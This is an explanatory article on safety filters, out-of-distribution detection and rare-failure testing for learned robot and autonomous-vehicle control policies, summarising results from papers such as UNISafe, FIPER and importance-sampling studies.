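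With the filter on in the final test, the policy trained this way scored 214 out of 250, compared with 200 for one trained with no filter and no penalties. The share of training steps that broke a limit fell from 83% to 0.2%, but each step took about five times as long. The policy also came to depend on the filter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched it off, the policy's score fell to 31, while the policy trained without a filter scored 222. A penalty ten times as large kept the average score at 211 with or without the filter, but every policy broke the limits when it flew without a filter.

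In theory, the filter need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with a filter can still reach the best performance that safety allows. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar result to a perfect filter, which blocks every action that would make failure unavoidable and leaves all others unchanged. They note that their own learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

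Engineers also have to choose which action to record when a filter overrides the policy. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate towards a wall and the filter brakes instead. If the recording pairs "accelerate" with the safe stop that followed, a safety critic learns that accelerating there is safe. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains its critic on the action carried out. Some learning algorithms need the proposed action to update the policy, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment. The resulting estimates are valid only while the filter is on.

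A filter that works well also leaves the safety critic without new examples of danger, so Zhang and colleagues keep old ones, as Lipton and colleagues did. The critic also has to evaluate states that the ordinary policy seldom reaches, so Zhang and colleagues let the fallback policy take control in some runs. These runs take extra robot time and don't help train the task policy.

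## Recognising states the model has never seen

A risk model produces a forecast for every state, including states unlike anything in its training data. For these out-of-distribution states, the forecast is a guess, and often an optimistic one. When the car that learned to brake on dry roads drove onto ice, its model still predicted 20 m to spare. Most training recordings consist largely of safe states, so a network tends to predict safety for unfamiliar inputs too.

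Reachability can add to the optimism, because it scores a state by the best available action. Suppose ten actions are available in an unfamiliar state and all lead to failure. If the network has a 10% chance of wrongly giving each a positive value, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The fallback policy then chooses that action.

### Building a safety filter from camera images

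Much of the work on this problem concerns latent safety filters, which apply reachability to systems that engineers observe through cameras. One example is Nakamura and colleagues' filter for the robot arm and the bag of sweets. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes how to build such a filter and how it fails.

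Engineers first train a world model on recordings. Its encoder compresses each image into a latent state. A failure classifier then gives each latent state a margin, which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is a failure. The safety Bellman equation uses these margins to assign each state the worst margin on its best possible future. Reinforcement learning solves the equation using only trajectories that the world model simulates, each up to 20 or 30 steps long, so no real robot has to fail during this stage.

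The result is a value function and a fallback policy. While the robot is running, the filter predicts the latent state that each proposed action would lead to and checks its value. The value function, the fallback policy and this check all depend on the world model, so an error in it affects all three.

Seo and colleagues show such an error with a simulated car that has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The training images never showed the car inside the rectangle. When the world model simulated a drive into it, the car vanished from the rectangle in the predicted images and reappeared in a safe place. A filter trained on such simulations learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

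### Signals of novelty

One way to detect unfamiliar states is to estimate their density, meaning how common similar states are in the training data. Another is to measure the reconstruction error of a network trained to compress and rebuild images. A high error suggests that the image is unlike those in the training data. A third is to compare the predictions of an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Their predictions are similar where the data are plentiful, but may differ elsewhere because training did not constrain them there.

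The vanishing car shows why checking only the predicted state can fail. The world model predicted an ordinary state in a safe place, which has a high density. The step that led there was unusual, so Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty for each combination of latent state and action.

Safety filters also need to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from randomness. Suppose a robot pushes a wooden block that slides between 1 and 3 cm, depending on tiny differences in contact. More recordings won't make the distance predictable, but the robot can still push the block safely if every distance in that range is harmless. A filter that treats all unpredictability as a warning would stop the robot from pushing it.

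Each network in Seo and colleagues' ensemble predicts a bell curve for the next latent state, with a centre and a width. The width represents randomness. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is

u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions,

where entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The version they use, the Jensen-Rényi divergence, has a simple form for two networks whose curves have the same width σ and centres a distance d apart, along a single dimension:

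u = −ln[(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²)) / 2].

If the centres are 1 apart and the width is 2, u is about 0.03, because the two curves overlap almost completely. If the width is 0.25, u is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks, because each network predicts a different outcome with little uncertainty. A cruder measure that uses only the distance between the centres gives both cases the same score.

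The ensemble has ten small networks for the car and five for the robot arms. Seo and colleagues kept these networks separate from the world model because an ensemble of world models gave less reliable estimates in their tests. But they acknowledge that the small networks may not reflect the world model's own errors.

### Adding uncertainty to the failure set

The UNISafe method treats a predicted step as a failure if its uncertainty is above a threshold ε. It sets ε by conformal prediction, using recordings kept out of training. In the simulated tests, each recording's score is the level of uncertainty that only 5% of its steps exceed. For a new recording made under the same conditions, there is then at least a 95% chance that 95% of its steps will fall below the threshold. Using the highest uncertainty in each recording instead made the threshold so high that too many unfamiliar steps passed.

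The new margin combines known failures with unfamiliar steps:

margin = min{l(z), κ × (ε − u)}.

Here l(z) is the failure classifier's output for the latent state z, and κ is a positive constant. Suppose ε and κ are both 1. If the classifier outputs +1 for a state but the step leading to it has an uncertainty of 1.4, the margin is −0.4, so the step counts as a failure. In the simulated drive into the purple rectangle, such a step would get a negative margin even though the car seems to end up somewhere safe.

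UNISafe then applies reachability to this margin. A state gets a negative value if every course of action leads either to a known failure or to an outcome on which the ensemble's predictions disagree. The fallback policy therefore learns to turn back while familiar actions are still available, whereas an ordinary novelty detector only raises an alarm. If the uncertainty of even the fallback policy's action exceeds the threshold, the robot should stop and ask for human help.

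### Tests with a car, blocks and a Jenga tower

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moves at 1 m/s and can only steer. In one experiment, none of the 1,000 recordings entered the failure set, so the filter had to identify every danger from uncertainty alone. They compared its judgements with an exact solution:

| Measure of unfamiliarity | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe | Runs that stayed safe |
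|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 4.9% | 6.9% | 96.7% |
| Distance between centres only | 2.8% | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| Largest predicted randomness | 11.9% | 21.5% | 79.0% |
| Density of state and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 76.9% |
| Density of state only | 43.8% | 0.7% | 64.0% |

The density of the state alone missed nearly half of the unsafe states, as the case of the vanishing car suggests it would. The divergence was only slightly better than the distance between centres, but this car's motion has little randomness for the divergence to separate out. The result also depended heavily on the threshold. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3, the share of unsafe states judged safe rose from 4.9% to 56%.

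In a second experiment, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The data consisted of 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, a few of which hit the obstacle. A plain latent filter, with no measure of uncertainty, classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, the plain fallback policy kept the car safe 63% of the time, compared with 82% for UNISafe's policy. Over all the roughly 10,000 starting positions, however, the plain policy did slightly better, at 98% against 97%.

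UNISafe's advantage over the plain filter in judging states disappeared when Seo and colleagues added more data. With no random drives, UNISafe's balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe states equally, was 84%, while the plain filter's was 50%, no better than guessing. With 500 random drives, 8.9% of the recorded states were unsafe and both filters reached 97%.

The next test was harder. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The arm's own policy came from reinforcement learning, and each filter had 1,000 runs:

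| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, distance between centres only | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but overrode more than a third of the actions to do so. Seo and colleagues write that it had the lowest failure rate, although the version with the cruder uncertainty measure failed slightly less often. That version left 28% of the tasks unfinished, so separating epistemic uncertainty from randomness here mainly helped the arm complete more tasks. Adding examples of failure also helped, since the filter trained only on successes still failed in 28% of runs.

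With blocks of varying size, weight and friction, the arm failed in 52% of runs with no filter, 49% with the plain filter and 22% with UNISafe. In the original task, Seo and colleagues also tried a policy that imitates demonstrations. The plain filter raised its failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe reduced the rate to 15% but left 28% of the tasks unfinished.

A simpler remedy is to subtract the uncertainty from the reward while training the policy. A policy trained this way still failed in 63% of runs, and adding UNISafe reduced this to 26%. With the penalty alone, the policy can still take an uncertain step if the reward is high enough, whereas the filter blocks uncertain steps regardless of reward.

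Finally, a real robot arm pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. The training data contained 720 recordings, of which 90 ended in failure. Seo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the plain filter, even though the plain filter had a more cautious alarm threshold. This test measures only whether the filter prevents a collapse, so a filter that froze the arm at the start would have had a perfect score. A person controlling the arm with UNISafe could still pull out blocks, but the paper doesn't report how often.

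### Unfamiliar but harmless

UNISafe relies on the assumption that unfamiliar steps are dangerous, but the car experiments needed an exception. The car could avoid the obstacle by driving out of the area covered by the recordings, which was safe but unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A real robot does not have such information when it meets something unfamiliar but harmless.

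They reply that UNISafe reacts to unreliable predictions, not to every change in appearance. When they changed the colour of the target Jenga block, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the arm continued. The arm stopped only when the scene looked very different from the training images. They add that more data would make the filter less restrictive.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found that this caution can keep a robot from finishing its task. In their simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They created a mismatch between the world model and reality by changing the length of the model's time step or delaying the camera images. UNISafe then had the lowest failure rate of the methods they compared, but it often did not finish the task, because the ensemble kept disagreeing and the fallback policy kept taking over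 until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that ensembles disagree more often in complex tasks with many kinds of contact. Their own filter failed somewhat more often than UNISafe but completed more tasks.

The same problem arises when monitoring robots that learn by imitation. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* describes FAIL-Detect, which trains a novelty detector on successful runs alone. In the version that worked best, a network learns to turn the observations from those runs into numbers that follow a known bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce numbers too large to fit that distribution, so FAIL-Detect compares the sum of their squares with a threshold that varies over time.

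Several scores were tested on four simulated tasks and two real ones. The best score for each task had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score for each task could be identified only from the results.

In one of the real tasks, the researchers gave a green towel to a robot that had trained to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. One of its policies still succeeded in 76% of 50 runs and another in 52%, so the new towel was often harmless. But detectors calibrated only on familiar runs sometimes flagged nearly every run in unfamiliar conditions like this, including the successes. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions reduced the false alarms, but engineers can do this only after encountering them. The researchers also argue that many of the flagged successes were slow or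 jerky and perhaps should count as failures.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a predictor that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER trains a network on observations from successful runs to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights. The copying error is small for familiar observations and usually large for new ones.

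FIPER measures uncertainty about actions by drawing many possible plans from the policy and calculating their entropy. If half of the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, the entropy is low because each plan follows one of two clear routes, even though the routes are far apart. The entropy is high when the plans scatter in all directions. FIPER adds up each signal over a short window so that one strange image doesn't trigger an alarm.

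Over five tasks, two of them on real robots, an alarm that required both signals caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. An alarm that either signal could trigger caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. The alarm that required both signals went off, on average, 30% of the way through the maximum run time.

However, these results use a threshold with no conformal guarantee. With the varying threshold, which has one, FIPER caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes, and the average alarm came 47% of the way through. Even this false-alarm rate exceeds the researchers' limits of 1% to 10%, probably because the test included changed conditions that the guarantee doesn't cover. They also used the same recordings for training and calibration, which, strictly speaking, breaks the guarantee.

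FAIL-Detect and FIPER monitor policies learned from demonstrations, and neither study tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Failure in these studies usually means an unfinished task, such as a badly folded towel, so their figures are only indirect evidence about predicting accidents.

### Familiar-looking but dangerous

UNISafe's conformal threshold, like those for detecting failed runs, limits false alarms but not missed dangers. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only familiar data, and that the world model's prediction can be wrong even for a step that counts as familiar.

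Cao and Bansal built an example of this. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car went 1.5 times as fast. The images and steering commands still resembled the training data, so the models in the ensemble made the same wrong prediction. The ensemble's uncertainty was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle with UNISafe switched on.

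Another adaptive filter, ACoFi, also failed. It becomes more conservative when the value function differs from its training target, but both came from the same faulty world model, so they matched.

After every step, Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. It uses recent errors to draw a circle, or its equivalent in many dimensions, around the next prediction. It then finds the lowest safety value in this region and uses it to judge the action. For example, if the predicted state has a value of +0.3 but a state within the region has a value of −0.1, the filter overrides the action.

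The size of the region adapts as the robot moves. In the experiments, the filter aimed for 80% of the errors to fall within the region. It set the region's size using a percentile of past errors, which started at the 80th, rose by 4 points after an error outside the region and fell by 1 point after an error inside. A maximum radius, calibrated on earlier recordings, stopped the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors jumped, the region grew and the filter steered away in time.

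Cao and Bansal then tested four filters on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each filter in each of three conditions, making 480 runs. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, but the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. Their explanation is that old images look perfectly familiar, so UNISafe doesn't respond to them strongly enough.

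The new filter can respond only after the world model has made an error, which is too late if the first error is failing to predict the accident itself. The guarantee is also weak. With the settings of the globe task, it ensures only that in 95% of 100-step runs, the error falls outside the region in at most 47% of steps. It limits prediction errors, not failures, and it assumes that runs with the filter on resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal recognise this last problem and make no formal claim of safety. They also defend the filter's unfinished runs by arguing that a robot can try again after stopping, whereas a failure may be irreversible.

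### Hazards that disappear in compression

A danger can also look familiar because the encoder has discarded the part of the image that shows it. World models learn to predict the next latent state, and they can do this well without encoding every object in view. If a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same latent state, a filter that uses only this state and the proposed action cannot distinguish them. An ensemble given the same inputs will also have the same uncertainty for both scenes.

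Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a way to measure how many safe steps a filter must refuse in order to block the dangerous ones. They sort recorded steps into cells of similar latent states and actions, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe steps that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous step. Suppose one cell contains 60 safe steps and another contains 40 safe steps and one dangerous one. The overlap is 40%, because a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse those 40 safe steps to block the dangerous one. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is the lowest share of safe steps such a filter can refuse while blocking every dangerous step. Real filters can distinguish between steps in the same cell, so the overlap is not a strict limit for them.

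They tested three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block placed at random. The block was visible in the camera images. The first design used the latent state of an ordinary world model, the second added safety labels to the world model's training, and the third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Each filter used a conformal threshold meant to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions:

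| | Ordinary world model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted when the block was the danger | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had effectively left out the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter based on this model classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter based on the separate encoder distinguished them in 86% of pairs. With the separate encoder's filter, the ball also reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from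 37% to 6% for walls and from 11% to 1% for the block.

They calibrated their conformal threshold on dangerous actions, so unlike UNISafe's it limits missed hazards, but only on average across all hazards. Most of the hazards involved walls, which the filter could infer from the ball's position, so its overall miss rate stayed near 2% even though it accepted more than 15% of the actions that the block made dangerous. The limit also assumes that hazards encountered in use resemble those in the calibration data, which came from random actions, not the planner's choices.

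Mootz and colleagues tested only one maze and one world model. The separate encoder kept the block because its training data included collisions with blocks, labelled as dangerous. If the labels left out a kind of hazard, such as the horse beside the drone's path, training would not specifically teach the encoder to keep the part of the image that shows it.

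## Searching for dangerous states before deployment

A safety filter acts only when the system is close to a dangerous state. Engineers prefer to find such states earlier, in simulation or on a test track, while they can still retrain the policy or limit where it runs. The simplest method is random testing, in which they sample starting conditions in proportion to how often they occur in real use, run the policy from each one and count the failures.

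### What an uneventful test proves

If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n × p reaches 3. So after n runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million runs, all without a failure. A policy that fails once in two million runs meets this target but has only a 22% chance of passing the test.

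Measuring the rate takes far more runs than putting a limit on it. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs N needed to estimate a failure rate μ with a relative error of ε:

N > (1 − μ) / (μ × ε²)

Estimating a rate of one in a million with an error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, and a rate of one in a billion takes about 100 billion.

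*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) describes a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Under the 3/n rule, the carmaker would have to test its car for about 300 million miles without a crash to be confident that it was worth deploying, and would have to start again if it retrained the driving policy. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) uses "curse of rarity" to mean the combination of rare dangerous events and a huge number of possible situations in which to look for them.

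### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues looked for failures with a failure predictor, a risk model f(x) that estimates the probability that a run starting from condition x will fail. One system they tested was a simulated humanoid that started in a random standing pose and had to avoid falling. They trained five agents, each for just under 300,000 episodes, and the median agent fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Testing that agent on as many random episodes as it was trained on would have had about a 7% chance of finding no failures. Training a predictor on the agent's own failures would have taken many times longer.

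Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the training process had already recorded those falls. The team trained the predictor on these records, with the stage of training as an extra input. This works only if early and late versions fail in related ways. Suppose an early version falls 100 times as often as the final one, but from the same poses in the same proportions. Its records then contain 100 times as many examples showing which poses are difficult. A predictor trained on them may overestimate the probability of a fall from every pose, but it still ranks the poses correctly, and the search needs only the ranking.

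To search for a failure, the algorithm draws a large batch of starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new batches until the agent fails. Scoring a condition takes almost no computation compared with running the agent. On the humanoid, the search found a failure after a median of 33 runs, a 3,100-fold reduction. On a simulated car that had to avoid the walls of randomly shaped tracks, it took 5 runs instead of 1,000, a 198-fold reduction. Including the time needed to train the predictor, the search was 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car.

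A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. On the humanoid, it needed a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure, still 11 times fewer than random testing. It found none for one of the five agents, although that agent still failed from other poses. An agent can learn to handle the cases it trained on without losing the underlying weakness, so engineers who retrain a policy on the failures they have found need new cases to check whether the weakness is gone.

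### From failures to a failure rate

A search that concentrates on difficult conditions produces far more failures than ordinary use would. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight. If p(x) is the natural probability of a starting condition and q(x) is the probability that the test programme chooses it, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. A failure from a condition that the programme chooses 100 times as often as it naturally occurs counts for a hundredth of a failure.

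Suppose 1% of starting conditions lead to failure with a probability of 0.01, and the rest never do. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so random testing takes about a million runs to produce 100 failures. If engineers test only the dangerous 1%, they get 100 failures in 10,000 runs, which is 100 times fewer. Each failure gets a weight of 0.01 because the dangerous conditions make up 1% of all starting conditions, so the estimate is 100 × 0.01 / 10,000, which equals the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

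Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from choosing conditions in proportion to p(x) × √f(x). Because of the square root, the programme oversamples a condition with 100 times the risk only 10 times as much. If the predictor overestimates every probability by the same factor, the programme still samples each condition at the same rate.

With the predictor, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three of its true value in 95% of attempts took 750 runs for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid. Random testing took 11,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a search ends at the first failure of any kind, while an accurate estimate needs enough failures of every kind that matters.

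The estimates also helped to choose between policies. Among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed during random testing, so random testing could not rank them. The version selected using the predictor's estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

### A hazard that the predictor leaves out

Now suppose another 0.1% of starting conditions lead to failure with a probability of 0.1, but the predictor gives them a risk of zero. They raise the true failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The test programme never chooses them, so 10,000 runs still produce about 100 failures and an estimate of 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. The results don't reveal this error, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000 and more runs would only narrow it around the wrong number.

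The formula is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero for every condition that can lead to failure. A very small q(x) is almost as bad as zero. If the programme chooses the missed conditions once in 100,000 runs, each failure there has a weight of 100. About 99 test campaigns in 100 would include no such failure, and their estimates would be half the true rate. The remaining campaign's estimate would be about 50 times the true rate. Engineers run only one campaign, so their estimate could be far off even though the average over all campaigns is right.

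Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that missed conditions often lead to underestimates, but point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk. Their humanoid predictor also gave higher risks to poses unlike those in its training data. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it includes several failures. In the example, random testing would need about 25,000 runs to see five failures. Random tests can reveal hazards the predictor misses, but finding one this way takes as long as it would without a predictor.

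In the original experiments, the estimates could be checked against 5 million random runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. A team that could run that many tests on its own system would not need the predictor. No choice of tests can reveal a condition that the simulator leaves out, such as ice on the road. Only hazard analysis beforehand or novelty detection during operation could catch such a condition.

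### Disturbances during a run

The failure predictor chooses only how a run starts, but many accidents come from what happens later, such as a series of gusts that each push a drone a little further off balance. Adaptive stress testing finds such sequences with a second reinforcement learning agent, which controls the disturbances and tries to make the system fail. In one application that Corso and colleagues describe, the agent controlled a pedestrian's movements and the errors in a car's sensors, and earned a reward when the car hit the pedestrian.

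An agent with full control could make almost any car fail by moving the pedestrian in absurd ways. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. This gives engineers a realistic accident to study, but the search may settle on that one kind of failure. If a drone can crash to the left in 1 run in 10,000 and to the right in 1 in 12,000, the search may report only crashes to the left. The search also doesn't estimate how often the drone crashes overall.

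Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, combine control over disturbances with importance sampling. A neural network looks at the current state and decides how likely each disturbance should be at this step of the test. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for its steps:

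weight = Π [natural probability of the disturbance / probability in the test]

Suppose a strong gust naturally hits the drone in 1% of steps, but the network raises this to 50% whenever the drone is already tilting. If the drone tilts for three steps and a gust hits each time, the run has a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)³, or 8 in a million, provided the network leaves the probabilities at the other steps unchanged. Long runs are difficult because small differences multiply. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 17,000.

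Delecki and colleagues need examples of failures to train the network, but they need a trained network to find failures quickly. They address this by counting near misses as partial failures. The algorithm maintains a set of runs and repeatedly proposes replacements. It always accepts a new run with a higher weight under this softened definition of failure, and sometimes accepts one with a lower weight. After each round, it trains the network to make the disturbances in the current set more likely.

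They tested the method on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten estimates per system. The cross-entropy method in the table also learns which disturbances to test, but uses the same probabilities in every state. The policy-gradient method is the earlier one by Corso and colleagues.

| System | True failures per 100,000 runs | Average error, random testing | Cross-entropy | Policy-gradient | State-dependent |
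|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The "true" rates come from 10 million random runs, which produced only about 200 failures for the pendulum. The pendulum's rate therefore has an uncertainty of about 7%, so the 6% error is as small as this comparison could detect.

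The pendulum is also a real example of the missed hazard. It can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates averaged 46% of the true rate and varied little from trial to trial, so repeating the test would have made an engineer more confident in the wrong number. On the two aircraft systems, the policy-gradient method did worse, estimating about a tenth of the true rate.

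All these methods need a model of how often each disturbance occurs in real use. If real gusts are twice as common as the model assumes, the weights are wrong no matter how well the search works.

### Test tracks with simulated traffic

In road traffic, the disturbances are mostly other drivers. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated background vehicles to test self-driving cars. An ordinary learning algorithm struggles with this task because nearly all its experience is uneventful. If only 100 steps in a million affect whether a crash occurs, the other steps mostly add noise to training.

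Dense reinforcement learning cuts the long stretches in which everyone drives responsibly from the training data and keeps the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles. The trained vehicles then create such moments more often than real drivers do.

The team tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, with augmented reality supplying the surrounding traffic. Collisions with simulated vehicles do no damage, so the car could face manoeuvres too dangerous to stage with real ones. The team reports that its approach makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. This is a much larger gain than Uesato and colleagues had for estimating failure rates, but crashes in natural traffic are extremely rare, which leaves more room for improvement. As with the gusts, converting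 test crashes into a real crash rate depends on knowing how often real drivers make each manoeuvre.

### Using the search to retrain the policy

A failure predictor can also be used to choose data for further training. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system from earlier in 2026 in which a specialist policy, trained on avoidable crashes and near misses, took over when the predicted risk was high. The paper extends the idea to walking robots and robot arms. Its criticality world model scores how likely a scenario is to end in failure, but doesn't simulate future states, despite its name. Training distorts the model's probabilities, so the scores are good only for ranking.

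Each round of the method has four steps:

1. The current policy runs in many scenarios, and the criticality model learns from the outcomes which ones lead to failure.
2. The model scores a large set of candidate scenarios, and the algorithm collects more data from those with high scores.
3. A copy of the policy, the specialist, trains on these data. The algorithm resamples them to bring the scenarios roughly back to their natural frequencies.
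4. When the robot is in use, a gate chooses the specialist if the risk score is above a threshold, and the original policy otherwise.

In step 2, the probability of choosing scenario s is

q(s) = (1 − ε) × score(s) / (sum of all scores) + ε / (number of scenarios).

The second term ensures that the algorithm never excludes a scenario completely. With ε = 0.1, it still samples a scenario with a score of zero a tenth as often as uniform sampling would.

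The gate is necessary because training on difficult cases can make a policy worse at ordinary ones. He et al. showed this in a small classification task with two training sets. The first covered ten kinds of exception but only one kind of ordinary case, and the second covered one kind of exception and ten kinds of ordinary case. Compared with the second set, the first raised accuracy on the nine kinds of exception that only it covered from 45% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92% to 71%.

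The table gives failure rates for robots before further training, after training on randomly chosen scenarios, and after training on scenarios chosen by risk:

| Task | Before | Random scenarios | Random scenarios, with gate | Chosen by risk, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot on rough terrain (simulated) | 0.036% | 0.036% | 0.034% | 0.015% |
| Robot arm under external forces (simulated) | 5.84% | 3.27% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
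| LIBERO manipulation tasks (simulated) | 1.87% | 1.82% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin two-armed tasks (simulated) | 14.4% | 20.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Real robot arm moving a banana | 11.2% | 18.1% | 8.5% | 3.7% |

The risk-based method had the lowest failure rate on every task, but it had more training rounds on the first two. With equal numbers of rounds, its failure rates on those tasks were 0.025% and 2.34%, still lower than with random scenarios. The second task provides the clearest evidence for choosing scenarios by risk, because both versions had the same training settings and the specialist was in control throughout. On the first task, much of the final improvement came from lowering the gate's threshold, with no further training.

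The other results are weaker. On LIBERO, the advantage over random scenarios with a gate was small enough to be due to chance. Without the gate, the specialists did worse than the original policies on both LIBERO and RoboTwin. In both, the gate relied on exact information from the simulator that a real robot would not have. The real robot's rates come from 50 trials weighted so unequally that He and colleagues calculate they are worth only about 12 equally weighted ones. In the manipulation tasks, failure also means an unfinished task, which is not necessarily an accident.

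### Testing the decisions that matter

All these searches can find failures, but they can't rule out others. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) offer a way to prove that no others exist in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, for systems whose states and transition probabilities engineers can list. The policy can be a neural network, as long as it always chooses the same action in the same state.

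Their method, importance-driven testing, starts by assuming nothing about the policy. For every state, a model checker calculates the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve and the lowest probability that any policy could have. The true value for the policy under test lies between these two bounds. The method then ranks each state by how much the choice of action there affects the highest achievable safety:

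importance(s) = safety after the best action − safety after the worst action

Both terms assume that the system takes the best available actions afterwards. For the boat on the river, the fork has an importance of 1, because one channel is safe and the other is certain to ground the boat. A state in the main channel has an importance of 0, because no action there can ground the boat.

The algorithm checks which action the policy takes in the most important states, deletes the alternatives from the model and recalculates both bounds. If the policy takes the main channel at the fork, the lower bound for every state upstream rises from 0 to 1, so those states need no separate tests. The upper bound initially describes whether failure is avoidable. As the algorithm checks more decisions, both bounds approach the safety of this particular policy. A state counts as safe once its lower bound reaches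 the required level, and as unsafe once its upper bound falls below that level.

Pranger and colleagues first tried this on a small grid where slippery tiles surround a pool of lava. The grid has 196 states, counting the four directions the agent can face. The algorithm classified 145 states as safe and 51 as unsafe after checking the policy's action in 33 of them. When it picked states at random, it had to check almost all of them. This policy had always started from the same place during training. A second policy, trained from random starting states, behaved safely in every state where that was possible.

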